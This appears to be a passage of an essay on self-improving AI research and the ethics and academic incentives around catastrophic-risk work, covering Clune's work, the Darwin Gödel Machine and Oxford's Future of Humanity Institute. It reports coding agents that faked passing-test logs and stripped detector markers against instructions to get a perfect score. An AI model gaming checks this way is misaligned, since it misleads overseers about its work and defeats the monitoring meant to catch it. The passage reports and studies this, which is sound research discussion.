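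Clune used small probabilities to argue both for discussing AI's dangers and for investing in AI-GAs. He wrote that people would be foolish not to start discussing a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid, and that the same goes for dangerous AI. Elsewhere in the paper, he argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs producing general AI first would justify investing in them accordingly. The second argument holds only if the benefits outweigh the risks. Clune acknowledged this and believed that they do, but he did not quantify either.

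He also wrote that raising these possibilities was risky for his career, because many researchers would find them fantastical. His career shows no sign of damage. He later led a team at OpenAI, took up a research chair in 2022 and became a full professor in 2024. But he was already an associate professor when he wrote the paper, a rank that usually comes with tenure in the United States, and a more junior researcher with the same worries might have kept quiet.

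### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system to come out of this programme, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the newer system tests whether each change helps instead. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors, and the team came from UBC, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI.

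The machine consists of coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus ordinary software that lets the model read, edit and run programs. The agents rewrite only this software, and the language model stays fixed. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with higher test scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be picked. The parent examines logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a child. The child then attempts ten programming problems, followed by 50 more if it copes with those, and 200 in total if it looks like one of the best. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. This mattered because the best agent's line of descent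 included two agents that had scored below their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found improvements that a human engineer might have made, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or attempting a problem several times and choosing the best answer. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that made the changes fixed, progress soon tapered off, so the self-modification had contributed to the gains.

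This was still far from the runaway process Clune had described in 2019. The agents could not retrain the language model or alter the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. Later work has started to remove such limits. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Clune and others, makes the modification procedure itself editable, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. Other groups have also built on the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

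Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, with time limits and little network access. They recorded every code change and did not use the agents for real software. They warned that if a benchmark fails to capture everything people want from a system, repeated self-improvement could amplify the mismatch. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, and released the code.

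The agents cheated, however. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one that was supposed to test its code but instead wrote a fake log of passing tests. The log became part of its working record, so it went on as if the code worked. The researchers then set the machine to reduce such fabrication and scored it with a detector that relied on markers in the agents' output. Many of the solutions were genuine, but in some cases the agents removed the markers against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score.

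Nobody was harmed, so the statement about harmful behaviour is still accurate. But disabling a detector is what people would most need to prevent in a more capable system, and Clune had warned in 2019 that AI routinely finds strategies its designers did not intend. Sakana AI's researchers caught this behaviour by reading the record of changes. That works while the changes are few and simple enough to read, and Zhang and colleagues expected that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex for people to follow.

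### A workshop and a company

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, including its own successors, with little human input. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). By 2026 recursive self-improvement was an ordinary conference topic. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main annual meetings in machine learning, held a workshop on it in Rio de Janeiro that April, with Tencent and Meta as sponsors. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers.

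In their abstract for ICLR, the organisers asked how to build the algorithmic foundations for powerful and reliable self-improving systems. They sorted contributions under five headings, none of them about safety. The workshop's website had a sixth heading for alignment, security and safety, which they described as long-term stability and the risk that a system gets worse. This is safety in the engineering sense, and neither text mentions catastrophe. A call for papers is short and practical, so the omission is weak evidence of what the organisers believed, but doctoral students can learn from such a call what the field treats as part of the problem.

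Clune was one of eight listed speakers and panellists, six of whom had university posts. Another was Yuandong Tian, formerly of Meta. The programme gave Clune's affiliations as UBC and DeepMind and Tian's as "Stealth Startup". By then both had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which became publicly known the following month. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) put the company's value at $4.65 billion, although it had fewer than 30 employees and no product.

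The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the founders' announcement, which called AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence". In 2019, Clune had said that this sort of research was worth doing even if it was not the fastest path. Investors have less reason to fund research that is interesting but slow.

In July the company agreed to spend $410 million on cloud computing over several years. According to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Recursive's automated research system had already set records on three benchmarks, beating results that people had spent two years improving. That month Clune told Schlak, in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), that the chance of self-improving AI was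 about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on the subject at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that people still decided which part of the code to improve, and that AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results, a problem the faked test logs illustrate on a small scale.

### The 2026 defence

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026), Clune gave three reasons for his work. He expected superintelligence to cure diseases, relieve poverty and protect ecosystems, and thought these benefits outweighed the risks. He believed humanity would inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he could do was help make it safe. And he thought the same methods could improve safety, as in his group's work on programs that search AI models for surprising abilities and failures.

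Clune was still concerned about the risks, which he called tremendous. He said he had lost sleep over them and pointed to a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks that he had co-written with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. His colleague Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, argues differently. According to the interview series Thought Economics, Socher thinks several superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe towards zero. That might work if each could restrain the others, but it would fail if they shared a flaw, as systems trained by similar methods may well do.

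Benefits and inevitability had both appeared in the 2019 paper, but the claim that the knowledge is worth having for its own sake was missing in 2026. The simplest explanation is that Clune was answering a different question. In 2019 he was recruiting scientists, who like interesting problems, and in 2026 he was replying to people who asked how he could justify the danger. His motives need not have changed, but the omission suggests that he did not expect curiosity to persuade people who might be harmed.

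### "Too sweet"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks did much to make modern AI possible, was blunter about his motives. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Hinton, who then worked at Google, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

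The New Yorker's reporter was reminded of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. At his security clearance hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was explaining why resistance to the hydrogen bomb had faded. He and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme in 1949, when nobody had a design that looked workable, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found one by 1951.

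Hinton's answer is unusually direct evidence that a leading researcher could see a danger and carry on out of curiosity. He was familiar with the arguments. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected AI "no sooner than 2070", which made it easier to leave the problem for later. But his answer was a remark at the end of a conference, and he may have been partly joking.

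In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His forecast had changed most. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it. Hinton, too, had first justified his work by curiosity and later by inevitability, though he used inevitability to excuse work he had already done.

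### What the knowledge would have to be worth

Curiosity can justify research that might contribute to a catastrophe only if

K > Δp × L

where K is the value of the knowledge, Δp is the amount by which the research raises the probability of catastrophe, and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose that the catastrophe kills everyone alive, so that L is about 8 billion lives.

To compare the two sides, we also have to measure K in lives. One guide is how much people have been willing to pay for pure knowledge. The particle accelerator in Kitcher's example is the superconducting supercollider. Congress cancelled it in 1993, when its projected cost was about $11 billion, or roughly $25 billion in today's money. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, the supercollider would have cost as much as saving about 1,900 lives.

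If learning how intelligence arises is worth as much as one supercollider, the research breaks even when it adds about one in four million to the probability of catastrophe. A programme that added one in a million would have an expected loss of 8,000 lives, four times the value of the knowledge. If the knowledge were worth a hundred supercolliders, the break-even probability would be about one in 42,000. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. If the true figure is 10%, and one research programme is responsible for a ten-thousandth of it, the programme's expected loss is 80,000 lives, equivalent to the value of 42 supercolliders.

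Counting future generations makes the limit far stricter. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies a loss of at least 10 million billion lives, so one supercollider's worth of knowledge would justify an added risk of only about one in five trillion. Nobody could show that their work meets this standard, so the test would rule out much ordinary science. Critics have long made the same complaint about Hans Jonas's rule. Future people would benefit from the knowledge too, but most of them would still have it if somebody discovered it a few decades later.

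A better reply is that Δp may be negative. Small experiments in a sandbox can expose failures while they are still harmless, as happened with the missing markers, and if the research makes a catastrophe less likely, there is no need to defend doing it out of curiosity. Individual experiments could well reduce the risk, but it is harder for Clune to claim that the whole programme does, because he has described AI-GAs as the more dangerous route.

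The calculation also leaves out who takes the risk. For one person, a one-in-a-million chance of death is about as dangerous as a car journey of a couple of hundred miles, and many scientists would accept it for a great discovery. But 8 billion other people would bear the same risk without having agreed to it, and most of them care much less about the discovery. People impose small risks on strangers all the time, but drivers, for example, impose them on one another, hold licences and carry insurance, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. Requiring everybody's consent would stop all research, but it is reasonable to require that somebody other than the researcher decide whether the risk is acceptable. Clune has advised governments and tried to start a public debate, which helps, but he and his investors still make the decision.

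Clune's argument from benefits is much stronger on these numbers. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, getting it a year sooner would save 62 million lives, or 0.8% of everyone alive. That is worth more than 30,000 supercolliders. On that assumption, and counting only people now living, waiting another year is right only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points. Reasonable people can disagree about whether it would. Expecting smaller benefits, or giving any weight to future generations, strengthens the case for waiting.

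### Would someone else do it anyway?

If other researchers would make the same discovery anyway, a scientist who makes it first adds little to human knowledge and, by the same reasoning, little to the danger. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would do identical work at the same time, the one-in-a-million programme accounts for 800 expected deaths instead of 8,000, and for knowledge worth 190 lives instead of 1,900. The loss is still about four times the gain. Because inevitability reduces both in the same proportion, it cannot make a failed argument from curiosity succeed. If the work is completely certain to happen anyway, the scientist adds neither knowledge nor danger, and the only part of curiosity that remains is the wish to be the one who finds out.

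In practice the others would probably get there somewhat later, and this weakens the argument from curiosity more. The origins of intelligence will be just as interesting in ten years, but anyone who speeds up a dangerous technology leaves less time to prepare for it.

Clune's 2019 paper has a good reply to this. He argued that the manual path and the AI-GA path would teach people different things, so if one of them produced general AI, scientists would still want to pursue the other. A company that built general AI by hand would not have discovered how intelligence emerges from simple beginnings. On this view, curiosity would still be a reason to do AI-GA research. But then, even if general AI is inevitable, AI-GA research may not be. Clune also expected general AI from either path to speed up work on the other. If so, scientists could wait for the safer path to succeed and then use the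 resulting AI to learn how intelligence emerges faster than they could without it. Waiting would mainly disadvantage researchers who want to know the answer in their own lifetimes.

The argument from inevitability therefore depends on Clune's further claim that careful people make the outcome safer by taking part. Talisse and Aikin's objection to Kitcher supports him, since the field would otherwise be left to people who worry less. But any gain in safety has to be weighed against the preparation time lost. If an extra year of preparation would lower the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point, a researcher who brings self-improving AI forward by one week raises that probability by about one in 10,000, and has to make the technology safer by at least that much to offset the increase. Clune wrote that Recursive would prioritise safety and scale up its efforts as needed, but he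 did not say what share of the company's work would go to safety or what result would make the company stop.

It is debatable how inevitable self-improving AI was, or is. Bostrom, who fears it far more than most, predicted in the 1990s that people would probably create superhuman AI even with no guarantee of safety. Zhang and colleagues mention another group that was building a similar self-modifying agent at the same time. Large companies are also moving towards self-improving AI by their own methods. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models progressed as much in the past year as they would have in about two years at the earlier pace, and that AI help with coding accounted for most of the acceleration. METR considered this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the most useful evidence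 from publication.

But people in the industry have started to treat the pace of AI development as something they can choose. Newsroom America lists a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of the most advanced AI, partly because of recursive self-improvement. The same month, a physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The historical record is also less uniform than Clune suggested in 2019. Although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, nobody is known to have cloned a person.

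Judging by Clune's own account of the field, inevitability is a weaker defence of his work in 2019 than in 2026. In 2019 he said that very few scientists were working on AI-GAs and almost none on generating environments, and he urged others to join them. Another capable researcher or a widely read paper could have changed the timetable then. Now that a single workshop has 110 papers and several companies are pursuing the same goal, his leaving would change it much less.

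## What university careers reward

Jeff Clune wrote in 2019 that raising the dangers of his own approach was risky for his career. Few researchers publish such worries, so learning what others think means asking them. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams conducted fifteen long interviews with people who worked on general AI or on biotechnology involving pathogens. They wanted to know how scientists regard the governance of catastrophic risk, meaning the laws, funding rules and informal customs that might prevent a disaster.

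### Fifteen interviews

Nathan and Hyams began with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked interviewees to suggest others, and then looked for people who would fill gaps in seniority, field, location, gender and policy experience. More than a third of the fifteen interviewees were at the top of their field, and about half worked on AI. Four fifths were in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Some worked at companies or civil society organisations instead of universities.

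The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts, then reread them and reorganised the labels. For example, they grouped earlier labels for scientists as engineers and for a duty to be creative under one for scientists who presented themselves as neutral. They developed the most important labels into four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion.

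This method can show how people reason but not how many reason that way, and Nathan and Hyams did not aim for a representative sample. Only about seven interviewees worked on AI. Even a random sample of seven AI researchers would have a 21% chance of missing a view that one in five AI researchers holds.

### Curiosity and the engineering mindset

The engineering mindset is a strong curiosity about how something works or how to build it. Nathan and Hyams found that it can displace curiosity about governance. One senior AI researcher found policy boring and distressing, and would have preferred a world where they could avoid thinking about it. Another wanted to find out what thinking is, and said of like-minded colleagues that "we don't really care too much about the application".

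These researchers treated interest in governance as a matter of taste, and thought a scientist could lack it without neglecting a duty. They did not argue that governance was unnecessary. An epidemiologist thought it needed to happen but left it to people with a passion for it. This is different from weighing the arguments about catastrophe and rejecting them.

Nathan and Hyams suggest that curiosity is easier to sustain in science because experiments give feedback and political questions seldom do. They leave open whether specialisation makes the mindset inevitable or incentives produce it. It is hard to tell which by interviewing successful researchers, because if departments promote people for technical results, those who enjoy technical work will do best, and those who remain will truthfully say they are there out of curiosity.

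Many of the interviewees had opinions about policy, and they tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Much of Nathan and Hyams's evidence for indifference therefore consists of scientists' opinions of their colleagues. People who agree to such an interview may be unusually interested in the subject, or scientists may care more than they admit to one another, so that each wrongly feels alone. Nathan and Hyams could not tell which was true.

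Interviewees used "self-government" to mean government by scientists. They thought that nobody could regulate a new technology without the expertise of the people developing it, though an AI expert worried about putting foxes in charge of a chicken coop. Hardly any interviewees mentioned the other people a catastrophe would affect. Nathan and Hyams used "norms and persuasion" to cover influences beyond self-interest, such as academic fashion, the shock of a disaster and moral argument. A few interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, kept researchers interested in governance.

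### Collingridge misalignment

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, before they know what it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it to change it easily. Nathan and Hyams coined the term "Collingridge misalignment" for a pattern that makes this dilemma worse, in which the researchers who could steer a technology early disregard their influence, while those interested in governing it work in neighbouring fields and have little.

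One interviewee, who had watched DNA-synthesis companies develop norms for screening orders, was amazed that scientists designing new proteins had nothing similar. A computer scientist said that people developing general AI knew somebody would have to build institutions to control it, but saw that as somebody else's job.

The pattern has less discreditable explanations. Researchers at an early stage have the least evidence about what their work will lead to, so some may reasonably have nothing to say yet. Criticising a neighbouring field also carries little career risk, because its researchers do not referee your papers or vote on your tenure. If that is part of the reason, the misalignment comes from career incentives as well as curiosity.

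### Incentives that interviewees thought sound

The interviewees mostly did not complain about tenure and grants, though one might expect them to if these discouraged scientists from thinking about catastrophe. They attributed much behaviour to incentives, especially money, but spoke more favourably of academic incentives than of commercial ones. A senior microbiologist pointed out that anybody who breaks research rules loses funding. When Nathan and Hyams pressed a senior academic, who also had a role in a company, on what could make AI safer at the research stage, the academic hesitated and then suggested regulating big technology companies. Others blamed salaries. One described technical experts who went to Washington to work on policy and then returned to California for the pay.

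This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that scientists would gladly study catastrophic risk if tenure committees let them, but it shouldn't be relied on too heavily. The microbiologist was talking about obeying rules, which existed for handling pathogens, while general AI had few. A system can enforce rules well and still give nobody a reason to study a neglected danger. Most of the interviewees were also senior people who had benefited from academic incentives.

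One interviewee wanted research on predicting from a DNA sequence what the molecule might do, which would help companies recognise dangerous orders. The interviewee complained that funders preferred "sexier" work, that the research could be very boring, and that the problem had a reputation for being unsolvable. Nathan and Hyams count this as academic fashion, but it is also an incentive for scientists who need grants.

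### From a first job to tenure

Suppose a new assistant professor of computer science wants to study how general AI could cause a catastrophe. The choice of subject could hurt the candidate at several points before the tenure decision, which will come in about six years.

The candidate first needs somewhere to publish. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most thinking about the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. It became more formal in the 2000s, but much of the discussion was in online communities and a few research centres. Experiments became common only after about 2014. A computer scientist in 2005 would have struggled to find a leading conference that regularly published such work.

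This obstacle has since shrunk. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, listed papers on existential risk and AI in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *American Economic Review: Insights*, journals that would impress a tenure committee in philosophy or economics. Machine learning conferences now routinely accept papers on AI safety.

A harder problem is that novel work may not attract many citations before a tenure decision. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined research papers published in 2001 and treated a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that nobody had cited together before. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but less likely in the first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A paper published in the fourth year of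 a six-year probation has two years to collect citations before the tenure committee counts them.

Work on catastrophic risk also tends to cross disciplines. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko found in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017) that scientists who did interdisciplinary research received more citations but published fewer papers. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) studied more than 18,000 applications to an Australian government grant programme and found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding.

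Reviewers may also distrust what is new to them. In an experiment that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues published in 2016, 142 medical researchers each scored 15 grant proposals and gave lower scores to highly novel ones. These studies show that universities and funders penalise features that research on catastrophic risk often has. That is a good reason to expect a penalty for such research, but none of the studies was about catastrophic risk, so they do not measure that penalty.

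Closer evidence comes from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. Sandberg writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline. FHI began with none of these. Its first money came from James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology. In its early years, members sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal.

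The same pressure affected appointments. Hiring panels included academics from outside the institute, and candidates had to have produced work those academics could understand. It was nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. However, the European Research Council, a public funder, gave FHI's researchers €2 million to study decisions under deep uncertainty. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and does not claim to be unbiased, but his account is specific and includes the institute's mistakes.

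Reputation also matters. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics regarded AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. An AI researcher whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed said that only a small minority of colleagues took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously.

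In the experiments reported in *Crying Wolf* (2025), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues found that people hesitate to warn others about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. The participants included AI researchers. People hesitated more when the risk was speculative and when they would be the only one giving the warning. Both conditions applied to a lone assistant professor worrying about general AI in 2010.

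The studies and testimony above do not directly measure how working on catastrophic risk affects careers. That would require comparing tenure decisions for similar candidates who did and did not work on it. This evidence also leaves out the people most affected, who considered the subject as students but chose another because of their job prospects.

### What tenure protects

Tenure should help with at least the last of these problems, since a tenured professor can survive a reputation for eccentricity. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2025), which followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. After tenure, these academics produced more novel work but fewer highly cited papers, as we would expect if tenure frees people to try riskier ideas and some of those ideas fail. The finding does not show that they use this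 freedom to study dangers, because work that makes AI more capable can be just as novel.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, is the usual example of a professor who did. He had taught there for three decades and had co-written the standard AI textbook when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. He argues that giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue, the standard way of building AI, would be disastrous if the machine were sufficiently capable. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that the AI safety community was separate from AI researchers, and Russell stood out as the exception.

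Yoshua Bengio had been at the University of Montreal since 1993 and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but he made catastrophic risk the centre of his work only in 2023. He has said that he met the arguments years earlier and ignored them, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work. Tenure had protected him throughout those years, and by his own account he was held back more by attachment to his research than by fear for his job.

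Both men also had enormous prestige, which would have protected them with or without tenure. And because they are famous for speaking out, we can learn little from them about how many tenured professors had similar worries and kept quiet. Tenure does at least let worried professors act. Bengio was able to found LawZero, a non-profit organisation, without giving up his professorship. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that it would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives.

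### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

Most people at FHI had no such security. They worked on two- or three-year contracts, and the institute extended only about 30% of these contracts. Sandberg defends this policy because the university could hardly ever dismiss anyone, and short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. Short contracts also let Oxford close the institute by allowing them to run out.

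FHI was famous by then. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience, and at its peak the institute had about 40 staff. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave FHI £13.3 million as part of what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Much of the grant remained unspent. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

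The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg wrote that bureaucracy had gradually suffocated the institute, and that it took 308 emails before FHI could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. But he also wrote that FHI had invested too little in university politics, had seriously misjudged some of its messages to other parts of the university, and had partly failed to reorganise itself as it grew.

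Oxford said much less. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision was difficult and that the institute had made an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) quotes another statement, in which the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and that researchers elsewhere at Oxford would probably continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had given him a more specific reason, a lack of capacity to manage the institute. The philosophy faculty's chair declined to comment.

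Several explanations fit these facts. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought that the faculty wanted widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. If he was right, FHI was hurt by the same criteria that an assistant professor has to meet. Another possible explanation is that FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

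Other explanations have little to do with academic values. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom's management. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to lobby the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and its staff said this was badly received.

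Two scandals preceded FHI's closure. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, collapsed in fraud. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and concluded in August 2023 that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. It cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public, but it may have made FHI harder to save.

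The evidence mostly suggests that Oxford did not object to the subject itself. Within four months it announced a new AI laboratory in the same faculty that promised big-picture thinking about the future of AI. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on existential risk but in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI. Ough made this comparison before the Global Priorities Institute closed as well, at the end of July 2025, so it is now weaker evidence. The institute's farewell page gives no reason for the closure.

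FHI's history shows that outside money and influence on governments were not enough to keep a research group open at a university without its own department's support. This matters for research on catastrophic risk, which does not fit well into any one department and has often depended on donors. But FHI's history is poor evidence about tenure, because nobody denied its researchers tenure for their opinions, and a better-run institute studying the same questions might have survived.

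### How far universities have changed

While FHI was declining, its subject became popular. Transformer quotes Saphra, who was about to become a professor at Boston University, calling AI safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's. Krueger, who works on AI safety, holds a professorship in Montreal. These two appointments show that departments will employ people for research that many academics used to avoid, though two are too few to establish a hiring trend.

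The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. The annual number of safety papers more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research was also growing quickly. The observatory defined safety broadly, including work on making systems reliable or easier to interpret, so the share directly concerned with catastrophe must have been smaller. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index counted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2024, up 29% from 2023. That category also includes privacy and fairness, so the count doesn't show how much of the growth was in research on catastrophic risk.

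Funding has become easier to find, though much of it still comes from a few sources. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to advanced AI, including universities. In 2025 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects on the science of AI safety, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research. A young professor in 2025 could therefore apply to several funders who considered the subject important, which FHI could not do in 2005. According to Transformer, American federal agencies still have limited interest in funding this research.

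The popularity of safety research has changed students' incentives but not necessarily improved them. A doctoral student can now choose safety because it is fashionable, and some kinds of safety work are more fashionable than others. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that anyone would want to work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, since students needed advisers, funders needed recipients and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this field misguided and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders.

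### Safety research outside universities

By the time universities welcomed this research, much of the field was working elsewhere. Transformer argues that researchers who worried about catastrophe built their own institutions and became insular. They train at their own programmes, depend on a small circle of donors, and often post results on LessWrong, an online forum, before or instead of sending them to a conference. Many live in London or around San Francisco and have friends and partners in the same field. Researchers with similar fears may then read too much into ambiguous results, with few outsiders around to object. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of this circle.

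The researchers have practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Overworked peer reviewers in computer science increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. Researchers who expect general AI within two years also have little reason to spend six years earning tenure.

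Still, the arrangement may have prolonged the suspicion that led to it. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences, they often said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or that they did not know how to write such papers. Professors who never saw the work at their own conferences had little chance to change their minds about it. Even a good forum post also does little to help someone get a university job, so researchers who leave academia may find it hard to return.

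AI companies employ many other safety researchers and offer them things that universities cannot. At OpenAI the median technical salary is about five times the average doctoral stipend in computer science, and some research requires access to models that only their developers have. Professors risk losing grants if they study something unfashionable, but company researchers may not be free to publish, because their employer can stop a paper. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this influenced which projects people would take on.

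In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged researchers who care about safety to quit the companies building the most advanced AI. Talisse and Aikin's objection to Philip Kitcher applies here too, and the less careful people who stayed would also keep the best access to the models. Bengio's advice makes more sense if company researchers have little influence over decisions, if their presence reassures the public more than it should, or if they have good jobs to go to. A tenured professor risks little by giving this advice, while a 28-year-old who follows it may give up a large salary for another short contract.

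### A strain on counting papers

AI's effect on academic publishing may also soon force universities to change how they judge researchers. AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online server, before peer review. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Cole (2026) reported in May that arXiv would also ban people for a year for submitting carelessly produced AI text. In October, the limit's first month, submissions rose by another 4%, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

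A cap of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, far more than most tenure committees expect, so it will constrain few careers. The surge in papers that prompted it matters more. If software can produce a passable paper in an afternoon, committees can no longer learn much about a researcher from the length of a publication list. They might respond by reading a few papers closely, which would help a candidate whose work on catastrophic risk was slow and unusual. They might also rely more on famous conferences and letters from established professors, which would make such a candidate depend even more on the opinions of people who may distrust the subject.

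## What AI researchers say about catastrophic risk in surveys

Many of the scientists Nathan and Hyams interviewed described their colleagues as indifferent to catastrophe, but they could only guess what those colleagues thought. Thousands of AI researchers have given their own views in surveys, and the results seem to conflict. In one survey, about half of the respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

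### What researchers would review and share

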